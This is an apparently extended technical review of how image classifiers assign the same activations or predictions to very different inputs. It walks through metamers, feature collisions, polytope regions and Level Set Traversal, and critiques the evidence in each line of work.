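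Each search ran for 24,000 steps. The maximum length of each step's change to the image began at 1 and halved every 3,000 steps. The researchers compared each match with a million random pairs of training examples, and discarded any metamer that fell within the range of those pairs on any of the three measures.

The vision experiments used 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as bear, knife and truck. Participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds, then a burst of noise, and then chose one of 16 icons. Each participant saw only one version of each photograph, either the original or a metamer. About 20 people took part in each experiment. In an earlier laboratory version of the task, from the group's 2019 conference paper, people classified 88.8% of natural images correctly.

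Metamers made at early stages closely resembled the originals, and people recognised them. For all ten standard vision networks, people's recognition fell to near chance at later stages. The networks still recognised the metamers as well as they recognised the originals. Two speech networks gave similar results when people had to pick a word from a list of 793. People recognised metamers from networks trained without labels no better than those from networks trained with labels.

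Poor matches do not explain this, because the correlations between activations were generally close to 1 and the small differences in match quality did not predict which metamers people could recognise. The starting point is harder to rule out, because a search does not sample evenly from all the inputs that match. A noisy metamer proves that some noise matches a photograph's activations, but other inputs with the same activations may look quite different.

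Other networks also usually failed to recognise a standard network's late-stage metamers, which suggests that much of what a network ignores is specific to that network. Across networks and stages, people recognised the same metamers that other networks did, so researchers could use a set of other networks to screen metamers before testing them on people.

Training on adversarial examples made metamers easier for people to recognise, though still harder than natural images. Greater resistance to attack did not explain the improvement, since resistance and recognisability had a correlation of only 0.31 among 25 networks trained this way, which was not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet, one that blurs its signals before reducing their resolution and one that begins with filters modelled on the visual cortex. The two resisted ordinary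 adversarial examples about equally well, and both resisted the feature-matching attack of Sabour and colleagues better than the standard version, but people recognised the blurring version's metamers much more often. The ranking of networks can therefore depend on whether the search starts from a photograph, as in the feature-matching attack, or from noise, as with metamers.

This search requires the gradients of the system being studied, so nobody can run it on a person. *MAME* describes a way to use feedback from human viewers in the search.

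### Searching without gradients

Stretch-and-Squeeze, introduced in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025), uses an evolutionary algorithm instead of gradients, so that it could also work on recordings from a living brain. It tries to keep the activation of one chosen unit at its reference level while pushing the image as far as possible from the reference example at an earlier stage of the network. That stage can be the pixels, a middle layer or a late layer.

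The algorithm adjusts a code of 4,096 numbers rather than the pixels themselves. A separate network, trained on natural images, turns the code into a picture. In each of up to 500 rounds, the algorithm tests 50 codes and uses the best 30% to choose the next ones. A full run takes about two minutes.

Only one number has to match, so the results are not feature collisions in the usual sense. In the main experiments that number is one of ResNet-50's 1,000 logits, and the other 999 are free to change. In the test that moved pixels furthest on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, even the chosen logit fell by 34% on average. But the reference image had been synthesized to maximize that logit, and most of the resulting activations were still in the top 0.1% for natural images. The resulting images were further from the reference in pixel distance than two ImageNet photographs typically are from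 each other.

Tausani and colleagues then showed such pictures to 25 people, who chose from 12 categories. As with metamers, people recognised the pictures made for the adversarially trained network more often than those made for the standard one. Pictures made for the adversarially trained network became harder to recognise when the search pushed them away from the reference at a deeper layer, but for the standard network, those made at the late layer were the easiest to recognise.

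This does not contradict the results of Feather and colleagues, because depth means something different in the two experiments. A late-stage metamer copies the reference example's activations in a late layer, while a late-layer picture from Stretch-and-Squeeze has activations there that differ as much as possible from the reference example's. Tausani and colleagues draw a similar distinction, and add that their method explores the limits of a unit's tolerance.

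Two features of the method complicate the comparison. The picture-generating network favours natural-looking images, which Tausani and colleagues suggest is why their pictures lack the fine patterns usually seen in images made for standard networks. The search also did not always finish. In a related set of runs on the standard network, 87% of those that changed pixels reached the limit of 500 rounds, compared with 6% of those that changed the late layer. Changing pixels also gave less recognisable pictures on this network, and unfinished searches may partly explain why. They cannot be the whole explanation, because on the adversarially trained network the pixel runs also reached the limit most often (63%) but gave the most recognisable pictures.

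### When the loss stops falling too early

Gradient descent can stall long before the activations match. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(x − 10) and the reference example is x = 15, so the target activation is 5. If the search starts at x = 3, the pre-activation is −7, the activation is 0, and the loss is ½ × 5² = 12.5. ReLU has a slope of zero for negative inputs, so the gradient is also zero and x never changes.

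Feather and colleagues found ReLU layers difficult to match for this reason, because noise left many units at zero. They therefore calculate the gradient as if the slope of the ReLU at the matched layer were always 1. In the example with η = 0.1, x rises by 0.5 at each of the first 14 steps, until it reaches 10. The loss stays at 12.5 during these steps, then falls towards zero as x approaches 15.

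A tight pixel limit also makes the loss level off above zero, but the gradient does not vanish and many pixels are at the edge of their permitted range. Loosening the limit lowers the loss, as it did for CaffeNet. For some handwritten digits and small photographs, Sabour and colleagues had to loosen it so far that traces of the reference example became visible, which defeats the purpose of matching the features of two clearly different images.

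The search sometimes works better at a different layer. After CaffeNet was trained further on a photographic style task, searches at its last hidden layer often ended far from the reference example, while searches at the logits succeeded easily. Sabour and colleagues suggest that the extra training had made distances in the hidden layer less meaningful. Searching at the logits avoids this problem, but the hidden activations no longer have to match.

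### When a small loss hides a difference

A small residual can still change the predicted class, especially if later layers enlarge it, and averaging the loss can make the residual look smaller than it is. If the mean squared difference over 1,000 logits is 0.0001, the squared differences add up to 0.1, and a single logit could be off by as much as about 0.32. Sabour and colleagues tested 100 pairs, and 5% of the constructed images received neither the look-alike's class nor the reference example's. Residuals may be one reason.

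More steps reduce the residual, but slowly. In a linear layer, each step multiplies the part of the residual along a direction with singular value σ by 1 − ησ², where η is the step size. The search diverges unless η stays below 2/σ² for the largest singular value. If η is half that limit, the residual along a direction with a singular value one hundredth of the largest shrinks by only 0.01% per step and takes about 23,000 steps to fall to a tenth of its initial size. The loss therefore falls quickly at first and then slowly. The remaining residual lies in directions that pixel changes hardly affect, but the later layers may still respond strongly to them. The only way to tell whether they do is to run both images through the rest of the network and compare the logits.

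### Stopping at the edge

Even a successful search may only approach the edge of the set of colliding inputs. With the unit ReLU(x − 10) and a reference example of 0, the target activation is 0, and every input up to 10 collides with the reference example. A search that starts at 14 with η = 0.5 moves to 12, 11, 10.5 and so on towards 10. Its updates shrink as the activation approaches the target, and the gradient would be exactly zero if the search reached 10.

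In this case, the search ends beside the nearest colliding input, at the edge of the set of colliding inputs. The loss approaches zero and the logits agree, but neither shows that the set extends far beyond this point. A step of any size away from the starting image would preserve the match, but a small step back would undo it. To get past this edge, Li and colleagues changed the objective so that the search keeps moving after the activations match.

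## Searching for a whole region of colliding inputs

For a single ReLU layer, the inputs that collide with a reference example form a region with flat sides. Li and colleagues describe this region exactly and show how to search for its corners. Taking weighted averages of the corners produces any number of further collisions without more searching.

### The conditions for a collision

A ReLU layer receives a list x of d numbers. These are pixel values if it is the first layer, and the previous layer's activations otherwise. Unit i has weights wᵢ and a bias bᵢ, so its pre-activation is wᵢ·x + bᵢ. Let r be the list that the reference example sends to the layer. Another list x gives the same activations as r if and only if it meets two conditions:

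- For every unit with a positive pre-activation at r, the pre-activation at x has the same value.
- For every other unit, the pre-activation at x is zero or negative.

Only an equal pre-activation gives the same positive activation, while any pre-activation at or below zero gives 0.

Li and colleagues' proposition is that the lists meeting these conditions form a convex polytope. A polytope is a shape with flat sides, such as a polygon, and here it may extend to infinity. Convex means that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The proof has four steps:

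1. Each equality holds on a hyperplane, a flat set with one dimension fewer than the space around it.
2. Each inequality holds on a half-space, which is everything on one side of a hyperplane.
3. Hyperplanes and half-spaces are convex. If two points lie in all of these sets, so does the line between them, so the intersection is convex too.
4. Each equality removes at most one dimension. With N₊ active units, the equalities leave a flat subspace of at least d − N₊ dimensions, and the inequalities cut the polytope out of it.

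One reviewer of Li and colleagues' article pointed out that an intersection of half-spaces can be empty, and another asked what happens if several units define parallel hyperplanes. Neither is a problem when r comes from a real reference example, because r meets every condition.

The inequalities can leave a polytope with fewer dimensions than the subspace. Suppose a layer has one input x and two units that compute x and −x. At the reference example 0, neither unit is active, so d − N₊ = 1, but 0 is the only input that keeps both pre-activations at or below zero. The polytope can lose dimensions in this way only if some pre-activations at r are exactly zero. If all the inactive ones are strictly negative, a small enough step in any direction within the subspace keeps them negative, so the polytope has as many dimensions as the subspace.

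### A region in the plane

Take a layer with two inputs, x and y, and three units that compute x + y, x − y and −x. The reference example (1, 2) gives the pre-activations 3, −1 and −1, so the activations are (3, 0, 0). A colliding input has to satisfy

x + y = 3, x − y ≤ 0 and −x ≤ 0.

The equality restricts the input to a line. On that line, x − y ≤ 0 means x is at most 1.5, and −x ≤ 0 means x is at least 0. The region is therefore the segment from (0, 3) to (1.5, 1.5). For example, (0.5, 2.5) gives the pre-activations 3, −2 and −0.5, so its activations are again (3, 0, 0).

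This layer's weight matrix has no null directions, because x + y and x − y together determine x and y. The null-space search would therefore find no collisions here, and all the collisions on the segment are due to ReLU.

The region differs from a linear region, a set of inputs that switch on the same units. As *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) explains, linear regions are also convex polytopes, but inside one the network computes an affine function (a matrix multiplication plus a constant), whose output can vary from point to point. In the example, the reference example's linear region is the wedge where x ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, without the point (0, 0). The input (0, 4) is in this wedge, but its first activation is 4 instead of 3. The colliding segment is the slice of the wedge where x + y = 3.

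### When the region has corners

Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues (2018) had already written down the same equalities and inequalities in *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks* and worked out when the region is bounded. The input can move in some directions, called free here, without changing the values of the active units. The region is bounded only if moving far enough in any free direction makes some inactive unit positive, which requires more inactive units than free dimensions. The example in the plane has one free dimension and two inactive units, one bounding each end of the segment.

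Many real layers have too few units for this. A layer with 256 units and 784 inputs has at least 784 − 256 = 528 null dimensions, so the region contains lines that extend infinitely in both directions. A convex region containing such a line has no corners, because every point in it is the midpoint of some segment inside the region. Corners appear only if each pixel must also stay within its permitted range, which adds two inequalities per pixel.

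Behrmann and colleagues also checked the regions for a much wider layer of 3,500 units, using the MNIST test images. They assumed that the active units determined an image completely if there were at least 784 of them, the number of pixels in the image. Between 723 and 784 active units, only some regions were bounded, and below that range none were. In early experiments, the bounded regions allowed only imperceptible changes to the image, because the active units already almost determined it. Visible collisions are therefore easier to find for images that activate few units.

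### The search for a corner

Every point in a bounded region is a weighted average of the region's corners, or vertices, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Li and colleagues therefore look for a few vertices and take weighted averages of them. To find a vertex, they pick one inactive unit and minimize its pre-activation within the region. In the example, minimizing −x leads to (1.5, 1.5), and minimizing x − y leads to (0, 3).

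They search over the input image u directly, so the same method works at any layer. Let pⱼ(u) be the pre-activation of unit j for the image u, let tⱼ be the reference example's activation for that unit, and let i be the chosen inactive unit. The search minimises

(α/2) × Σ (pⱼ(u) − tⱼ)² + β × [pᵢ(u) + Σ |pⱼ(u)|].

The sum of squares covers the units that are active at the reference example, and the sum of absolute values covers the inactive units other than i. The numbers α and β set the weight of each part.

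- The squared term holds the active units at the reference example's values. Because it uses pre-activations, it still has a useful gradient when one of these units has fallen below zero, where plain feature matching can stall.
- The term pᵢ(u) pushes the chosen unit down. It goes on falling after the activations match, so the search does not stop at the edge of the region.
- The absolute values keep the other inactive units near zero. A vertex is a point where several inequalities hold with equality, so some of these units must be exactly at zero there.

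Repeating the search with a different unit i is meant to give a different vertex.

In the small example, the minimum of this objective can lie near a vertex rather than at one, or not exist at all. Choosing the unit −x puts the minimum at x = y = 1.5 + β/(4α). When α = β, this point is (1.75, 1.75), where the active unit gives 3.5 instead of 3. When α is 100 times β, it is (1.5025, 1.5025), so a large α gives a good approximation.

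Choosing the unit x − y fails for every α. Moving from (0, 3) to (−1, 4) lowers x − y from −3 to −5, which reduces the bracket by 2, while the penalty on the unit −x rises by only 1, so the search continues in this direction forever. But the unit −x is positive at (−1, 4), so the activations there are (3, 0, 1) instead of (3, 0, 0). Giving the absolute values more than twice the weight of the chosen unit would stop the search at (0, 3 + β/α), which is close to (0, 3) when α is much larger than β.

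A layer with 256 units and 784 inputs has a related problem. If its rows of weights are linearly independent, some change to the image lowers the chosen unit's value and leaves the other 255 unchanged. Without a limit on the pixels, the objective has no lowest value, and the image the search returns depends on when it stops.

Imposing the equalities and inequalities directly avoids these problems for a first layer and makes the task a linear program. Behrmann and colleagues did this for a layer of 100 units, with limits on pixel values, and obtained images resembling a 6 and a 4 that had exactly the same first-layer features as an image of a 3.

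### Results on handwritten digits

Li and colleagues first tested their search on a network with two hidden layers of 256 units each, which classified 96.64% of the MNIST test images correctly. The reference example was a 7, and the search targeted the first hidden layer. One set of searches started from the 7 itself and another from a different image. Each set had five searches, each driving down a different unit, which gave five vertices. They then made 2,000 random mixtures of the five vertices in each set and classified them.

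The table also includes their main experiments on photographs. "Confidence" is the probability the network gives to the reference example's class, and the distances are averages over pairs of images.

| Network and starting image | Confidence, reference | Confidence, mixtures | Distance between vertices | Distance between dataset images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, from the reference | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.33 | 10.21 |
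| MNIST, from another image | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.28 | 10.21 |
| VGG-16, from another image | 0.993 | 0.995 | 4,906.56 | 37,538.22 |
| VGG-16, patches, church to itself | 0.952 | 0.877 | 8,597.34 | 37,538.22 |
| VGG-16, patches, church to cleaver | 0.999 | 0.800 | 9,587.92 | 37,538.22 |

In every row, the network gave all 2,000 mixtures the reference example's class. The vertices that started from the 7 still look like 7s, though Li and colleagues consider them harder to read and argue that the network's confidence should have dropped. The vertices that started from the other image are clearly not 7s, so the network misclassified them.

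For the MNIST network, the 2,000 mixtures add almost nothing to the evidence from the five vertices. In a first layer, the pre-activations of a mixture of images are the same mixture of the individual images' pre-activations, so if every vertex reproduces each activation to within 0.01, every mixture does too.

The proposition also implies more than the experiment tested. The reference example belongs to the region, so every mixture of it with the vertices does too. If the vertices match exactly, one could gradually fade the 7 into the image that isn't a 7 without changing the first layer's activations.

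In the tables, a mixture counts as a successful collision if it gets the reference example's class, which is a much weaker test than comparing activations. A confidence of 1.0 doesn't show that the activations match either, because the probability rounds to 1.0 whether the top logit leads the others by 15 or by 30. Li and colleagues state that the activations of the vertices and the reference are similar, but the tables don't list the remaining differences.

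### Why mixing pixels can fail at a deeper layer

For photographs, Li and colleagues used VGG-16 and looked for collisions at fc6, the first fully connected layer after the convolutions, which has 4,096 units and receives 25,088 activations. The proposition applies to lists of these activations, so mixing two colliding lists gives another colliding list. But Li and colleagues mixed pixels, and the earlier layers generally do not turn a mixture of images into the same mixture of activations.

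A network with one input u shows how this can fail. Its first layer computes ReLU(u) and ReLU(−u), and its second layer adds the two. The inputs 1 and −1 give the first-layer activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both give the output 1. The point halfway between these activations, (0.5, 0.5), also gives 1, as the proposition requires. But no input produces it, since at least one of the two activations is always zero. The input halfway between 1 and −1 is 0, and its output is 0.

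*Geometry of Deep Convolutional Networks* (Carlsson, 2019) includes part of this restriction in its description of the region. When the previous layer ends in a ReLU, its activations cannot be negative, so the region must lie where all of them are zero or positive. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because (0.5, 0.5) in the example also meets it. Carlsson also calls computing the region for a fully connected layer intractable. Listing all its vertices is intractable, since their number can grow exponentially, but finding a single point or vertex takes only one linear program.

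In a network with several layers, the inputs that give one output form a union of polytopes, which may be separate from each other. Forets and Schilling (2023), in *The inverse problem for neural networks*, compute such unions exactly by working backwards one layer at a time and treating every combination of active and inactive units at each ReLU layer separately. One of their networks has two hidden layers of three units and approximates the curve x²/20. The inputs that give it an output between 100 and 105 form two intervals, from −80.88 to −77.35 and from 68.46 to 71.48. A weighted average of one input from each interval can be near zero, where the curve is also close to 0.

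With k layers of n ReLU units each, the number of pieces can grow like 2^(kn). Forets and Schilling found that listing them was infeasible for networks with many units per layer, although most of the pieces were empty. They suggest following one piece at a time and backtracking whenever it leads to an empty set.

### Results on photographs

The theory therefore doesn't guarantee that mixtures of photographs collide at fc6, so here the 2,000 mixtures provide real evidence. The network assigned all of them the reference example's class. If 0.15% of such mixtures failed, the chance of seeing 2,000 successes in a row would be only about 5%. Across the plain searches on photographs, including those in the appendix, the confidence for the mixtures ranged from 0.963 to 0.996.

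Mixing may have worked because the vertices are close together. In the plain VGG-16 search in the table, they are about 13% as far apart as two ordinary photographs. Over a small enough area, the layers before fc6 behave almost like an affine map, which preserves mixtures. A harder test would mix vertices from searches that started from different photographs, or mix a vertex with the reference example. At the first MNIST layer, such mixtures are certain to work if the vertices match, but at fc6 they might fail.

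### Images made of patches

The vertices in the plain searches differ mostly in fine detail, which people hardly notice. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a network's failure to distinguish such images may not matter. They add that this defence does not cover the difference between a vertex and the reference example, which people see clearly. To get vertices that also look different from one another, they searched only among combinations of real image patches:

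1. They cut 37,011,074 patches of 32 × 32 pixels from a tenth of the ImageNet images in each class.
2. They chose a starting image, divided it into patches and retrieved the most similar patches from the collection for each one.
3. They made each pixel of the new image a weighted average of the candidate patches at that position, with weights from a softmax.
4. They adjusted the weights, instead of the pixels, to minimise the same objective.

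Both main experiments started from an image of a church. The reference example was the same church in the first experiment and a cleaver in the second. The first is weak evidence of a fault, because an image that starts as a church and keeps its class may well still show a church. The second is more informative, because the network classified images composed to resemble a church as "cleaver".

But the match was also poorer when the search was restricted to patches, which is unsurprising because such a search has less freedom than one that can change every pixel. An exact collision at fc6 would leave the confidence unchanged, but the confidence fell from 0.999 to 0.800. The reported confidence is for the mixtures, so the drop could come from vertices that match poorly, from mixing them, or from both.

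One reviewer did not find the vertices convincingly different and saw clear traces of the reference example even in the images made of patches. Li and colleagues judged from their own inspection that the images do not resemble the reference example's class, and did not have a group of people label them.

Images reconstructed from their features with an added term that favours smoothness often resemble the original class. The usual explanation is that the smoothness term rules out adversarial patterns, but Li and colleagues' patch images have no such fine patterns and, in their judgement, still do not resemble the reference. They conjecture that a plain search instead stops near the edge of the region, where images may happen to resemble the reference. The metamers of Feather and colleagues count against this as a general explanation, because those searches also had nothing left to optimise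 once the activations matched, but their late-stage results often looked like noise.

### How large the regions are

Li and colleagues describe the regions as quite large, citing distances between vertices of 12% to 24% of the average distance between dataset images. The MNIST distance of 1.33, spread evenly over an image, changes each pixel by about 12 brightness levels out of 255. The change is about 13 levels for the plain VGG-16 search in the table and 22 to 25 for the patch images.

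These distances measure how far apart the searches ended, which can be much less than the size of the region. All five searches in a set start from the same image, and each tends to change it no more than necessary. The first MNIST layer has at least 528 null dimensions, and an image can move along them until some pixel reaches the end of its range, but five vertices span at most four dimensions. Random mixtures of the vertices also cluster near the centre. If the vertices are equally far apart and all sets of weights are equally likely, a typical mixture is about a quarter of the distance between vertices from the centre, or 0.34 for MNIST.

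The claim that networks are insensitive to large changes depends more on the distance from the reference example to the vertices, which the tables do not give. When the search starts from a different image and the result still looks like that image, this distance is probably close to the distance between two ordinary images. That would support the claim far better than the spread between vertices does.

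The experiments also use few reference examples. The main ones use one digit and three photographs, and the appendix adds others. Li and colleagues report finding regions near almost every example they tried. The proposition makes this plausible for any layer with fewer active units than inputs.

They suggest that a large region around a training example could show where a network generalises too far and needs more data, or which examples someone may have mislabelled or tampered with. They also propose training networks to have smaller regions. For any of these uses, the measured size would have to depend on the region itself rather than on how the search was run. In a first layer, linear programs can compute the region's width in any chosen direction within the permitted pixel range.

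Li and colleagues say that more training data cannot eliminate the regions, because they come from the activation function and not from the weights. This is correct for a layer as narrow as the first MNIST layer, where no choice of weights prevents collisions. But a ReLU layer with at least twice as many units as inputs can be injective with suitable weights. The weights also matter at fc6, because the weights of the earlier layers determine which of the colliding lists images can produce.

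### Activation functions that level off

Li and colleagues also expect approximate collisions with activation functions that saturate, or level off, such as the sigmoid, tanh and ELU (which resembles ReLU but curves towards −1 for negative inputs). They report no experiments with these functions.

The geometry does carry over if one allows a small error. Suppose every activation may differ from the reference example's by up to 0.001. The sigmoid always rises, so this tolerance gives each pre-activation an interval of permitted values:

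- If the reference example's pre-activation is 10, any value above about 6.9 is close enough.
- If it is 0, the new value must be between about −0.004 and 0.004.

Each interval amounts to one or two linear inequalities, so the permitted inputs to the layer again form a convex polytope. Saturated units act like the inactive units of a ReLU layer, and the others act like active ones. The size of this polytope depends on how many units are saturated at the reference example.

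Because such collisions are only approximate, Ozbulak and colleagues argue that the findings do not generalise easily beyond ReLU networks. For some newer functions, however, the approximation is very good. GELU, which many vision transformers use, maps −5 to about −0.0000014 and −10 to a number even closer to zero. Leaky ReLU never levels off, because it multiplies negative inputs by a small number, such as 0.01. It maps −5 to −0.05 and −10 to −0.1, and the gap grows as the pre-activations move further apart.

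## Moving towards another image while the prediction stays the same

Most of the searches described so far start away from the reference example and work towards its activations. A search can also start at the reference example, where the output already matches, and move towards a look-alike image while barely changing the output.

Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues introduced Level Set Traversal, an algorithm that moves one image towards another while the prediction stays the same, in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023). A level set contains all the inputs for which a function has the same value, like the points at one height on a map. Here, the function is the network's confidence (softmax probability) in the reference example's class. In one example, a photograph of a goose turns step by step into one of a Scottish terrier, and a normally trained ResNet-50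 classifies it as a goose with very high confidence throughout.

### One step of the traversal

Let r be the reference example, s the look-alike and x the current image, which starts at r. Each step uses the gradient g of the loss −log p, where p is the confidence in r's class. The gradient points in the direction in which the confidence falls fastest, so a small move perpendicular to it leaves the confidence almost unchanged. With the ImageNet settings and pixel values from 0 to 1, the procedure is:

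1. Compute the difference d = s − x.
2. Remove the part of d that lies along the gradient: d⊥ = d − (g·d / ‖g‖²) g.
3. Move x by ηd⊥, where η = 0.01.
4. Add a small correction in the direction opposite to the gradient, which raises the confidence. The correction changes each pixel value by at most ε = 0.002.
5. If the confidence is now more than δ = 0.2 below its value at r, stop and return the previous image. Otherwise, repeat the procedure, up to 400 times.

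Suppose d = (3, 4) and g = (0, 2). Then g·d = 8 and ‖g‖² = 4, so step 2 subtracts 2 × (0, 2) = (0, 4) and leaves (3, 0). With η = 0.01, the image moves by (0.03, 0).

This example loses most of the move, but an image with 150,528 pixel values loses very little. In that many dimensions, the part of a randomly oriented vector that lies along a given direction is typically only about 1/388 of its length. If nothing were lost, each step would remove 1% of the remaining difference, and 100 steps would leave 37% of it. Measured distances followed this pattern closely in a test on 500 images with the normal ResNet-50, where the root-mean-square difference from the look-alike was 0.141 after 100 steps, 0.052 after 200 and 0.019 after 300. The search therefore approaches the look-alike almost as fast as a cross-fade between the two photographs would.

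### Why the steps have to be small

A step perpendicular to the gradient preserves the confidence exactly only where the level set is flat. Suppose the confidence depends only on the distance from the origin, so the level sets are circles. A single perpendicular step of length 1 from (1, 0) leads to (1, 1), at a distance of 1.41 instead of 1. Ten steps of 0.1, each with a newly computed gradient, end at a distance of about 1.05, and a hundred steps of 0.01 end at about 1.005. The error in each step is proportional to the curvature and to the square of the step length. Halving the step length therefore quarters the error per step but doubles the number of steps, so the total error halves.

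The correction in step 4 offsets the remaining error. Without the correction, the average root-mean-square difference between the final images and their look-alikes was 0.093 instead of 0.008, presumably because the confidence fell too far and the search stopped early. Even a correction limit of 0.0002 reduced the difference to 0.007.

Earlier measurements help explain why the search can go so far. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the curvature of the boundary between classes near 1,000 small photographs, using two small networks, and found it almost flat in most directions. The difference between two photographs kept about 10% of its length when projected onto the 200 directions in which the boundary tended to curve most, compared with 25% for random noise and at least 60% for adversarial changes. *With Friends Like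 These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) reports that moving an image along the flat directions barely changes the class scores over a wide range of distances.

### Results on ImageNet

Balasubramanian and colleagues took about 1,000 ImageNet photographs as reference examples and paired each with five look-alikes from other classes. They tested normal and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a larger relative of DeiT-Tiny. The adversarially trained versions had learned to withstand changes of up to 4/255 in each pixel value. The table gives averages, and its differences compare the final image with the look-alike.

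| Network | Largest pixel difference | Root-mean-square difference | Confidence at the reference | Confidence along straight paths | Confidence across triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, normal | 0.046 | 0.008 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.746 | 0.029 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S, normal | 0.116 | 0.011 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.821 | 0.046 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

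For the normal ResNet-50, the largest pixel-value difference between an image and its look-alike averages about 12 brightness levels out of 255, and a typical difference is about 2. The two images are nearly indistinguishable, so the lack of a test with human judges matters little here.

For the adversarially trained networks, the final images stayed further from the look-alikes. The largest pixel differences are very large, but the root-mean-square differences are small, so only a few pixels can have changed that much. The training covered changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value, which limits the root-mean-square difference to 0.016. The averages here are 0.029 and 0.046, so the typical final image lies outside the range that the training covered. Some of these images contain visible traces of the reference example, especially for DeiT-S. Human judges would be more useful for these images,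 although Balasubramanian and colleagues consider them clearly closer to the look-alike's class.

### Straight paths and triangles

The search may follow a curved route, but Balasubramanian and colleagues found that confidence also stays high along a straight path from the reference example to the final image. For two of the networks, the average confidence along this path is higher than at the reference example, probably because of the corrections. The images therefore do not form a true level set, which would require them all to have the same confidence. Confidence drops rapidly if the line continues even slightly past the final image.

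Balasubramanian and colleagues describe the high-confidence region as containing a star-like structure, with straight limbs that extend from the reference example towards images of other classes. Any set of straight lines from one point is star-like by definition, so the interesting finding is where the limbs lead. They suggest that there may be as many limbs as there are images in all other classes, but the main experiment tried five per reference example.

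To see whether the high-confidence region is wider than these lines, they also sampled triangles with the reference example at one corner and final images at the other two. Each triangle had 66 equally spaced sample points, with 11 along each side. The two sides that meet at the reference example contain 21 of these points and are the straight paths already known to have high confidence. Without those 21 points, the average confidence would be about 0.37 for the normal ResNet-50 and 0.78 for the adversarially trained one. Much of the triangle between these paths therefore lies outside the high-confidence region for the normal network, but not for the adversarially trained one.

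Triangle averages also depend on how many steps the search runs. For the normal ResNet-50, the average was 0.91 after 100 steps, when the final images were still far from their look-alikes, and 0.56 after 400. The adversarially trained network's final images stay further from their look-alikes, which could raise its average. However, when the normal network's final images were about as far away, its triangles averaged between 0.61 and 0.70, still well below the adversarially trained network's 0.83.

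Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes ResNet-50 insensitive to larger changes. The evidence for DeiT-S is mixed. With adversarial training, the share of the triangle where confidence was at most 0.1 below the reference example's fell from 67% to 43%, but the share where it was at most 0.3 below rose from 73% to 76%. Researchers debate whether adversarial training generally causes excessive invariance.

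### How the result differs from an ordinary targeted attack

An ordinary targeted attack can also make a network classify a terrier photograph as a goose. It adds a small pattern to the photograph to raise the network's confidence in "goose". The final image of a traversal from a goose to a terrier is likewise a small-perturbation adversarial example relative to the terrier photograph, since the network still classifies it as a goose and it is within 0.046 of that photograph on average.

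Balasubramanian and colleagues made ordinary targeted attacks on ResNet-50 for 1,000 pairs of photographs and measured the confidence along the straight path from each attacked image to the photograph whose class it had taken on. The median confidence was high at both ends but fell to nearly zero in between, whereas it stayed close to 1 along the straight paths from Level Set Traversal. Attacks that match hidden features instead of the class, like those of Sabour and colleagues, also did not produce high-confidence straight paths.

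A little algebra shows what the straight path adds. Let q be the final image. The image at a fraction α of the way from r to q is

(1 − α)r + αq = [(1 − α)r + αs] + α(q − s).

The part in square brackets is a plain cross-fade between the two photographs, and q − s is the small pattern that separates the final image from the look-alike. Every image on the path is a cross-fade with a faint version of that pattern added. Somewhere along a plain cross-fade from a goose to a correctly classified terrier, the network must stop predicting "goose", but with the pattern added, its confidence in "goose" stays high all the way to the final image.

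The path shows that a single small pattern, scaled up gradually, keeps the prediction at "goose" throughout the cross-fade, and that the final image is connected to the rest of the "goose" region. It doesn't show that the network would confuse a goose with a terrier without the pattern. High confidence halfway along is weaker evidence of an error than high confidence at the end, because people may still see a goose in an even blend.

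### Other connected paths

A path that stays within one class does not by itself distinguish these images from ordinary adversarial examples. Fawzi and colleagues had already searched for such paths between images that CaffeNet put in the same class. Their method tests a straight path, moves its midpoint back into the class if necessary, and then repeats this for each half. They tried 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs, 1,000 pairs in which one image was an adversarial example, and 1,000 in which one was altered random noise. They found a path every time, usually close to a straight line. But they checked only the predicted class, so the confidence could have been low along the path.

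In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) instead measured the loss along straight paths between images. They used GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, and tested 5,000 pairs of ordinary photographs of the same class and 5,000 pairs made up of a photograph and an adversarial example. The highest loss along the path averaged 2.27 (median 1.79) for the pairs of photographs and 5.82 (median 5.99) for the pairs with an adversarial example. The medians correspond to confidences of about 17% and 0.25%.

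Confidence can therefore drop sharply along the straight path between two images, even when both are ordinary photographs of the same kind of object. High confidence all along that path is not a reliable sign that a network treats the two images as typical members of one class.

Vrabel and colleagues got around these barriers by bending the path. They took the point with the highest loss, adjusted it by gradient descent in directions perpendicular to the path, and connected it to both ends of the path with straight segments. In one example, they connected a photograph of a golf ball to a photograph of a revolver altered so that the network classified it as a golf ball. The first detour left smaller barriers, which they removed by repeating the procedure on each segment. On the examples they tested, they always found a path with low loss.

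They also connected pairs of synthetic images in a ResNet-18 with random weights, so such paths do not depend on what the network has learned. They conjecture that the high dimension of the input space explains the connections, but their argument assumes that outputs for neighbouring regions of inputs are independent, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

The barriers can help detect adversarial examples. Vrabel and colleagues trained a detector on the losses along straight paths from each image to a fixed comparison image of the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, it was 91.4% and 93.7% accurate against two advanced attacks, but only 69.8% against a simple one-step attack. An attacker might evade such a detector by using the comparison image as the reference example in Level Set Traversal, since the straight path to that image would then have no high barrier.

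More recent work has tested whether the regions have holes. Two paths between the same pair of images form a loop, and if a surface can fill the loop without leaving the class, one path can change gradually into the other within that class. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, joined four images of one predicted class in a loop and tried to fill it with a mesh. When part of the mesh left the class, they divided it further and moved the misclassified points back. They filled all 6,000 loops on six ImageNet classifiers, including ResNet-50.

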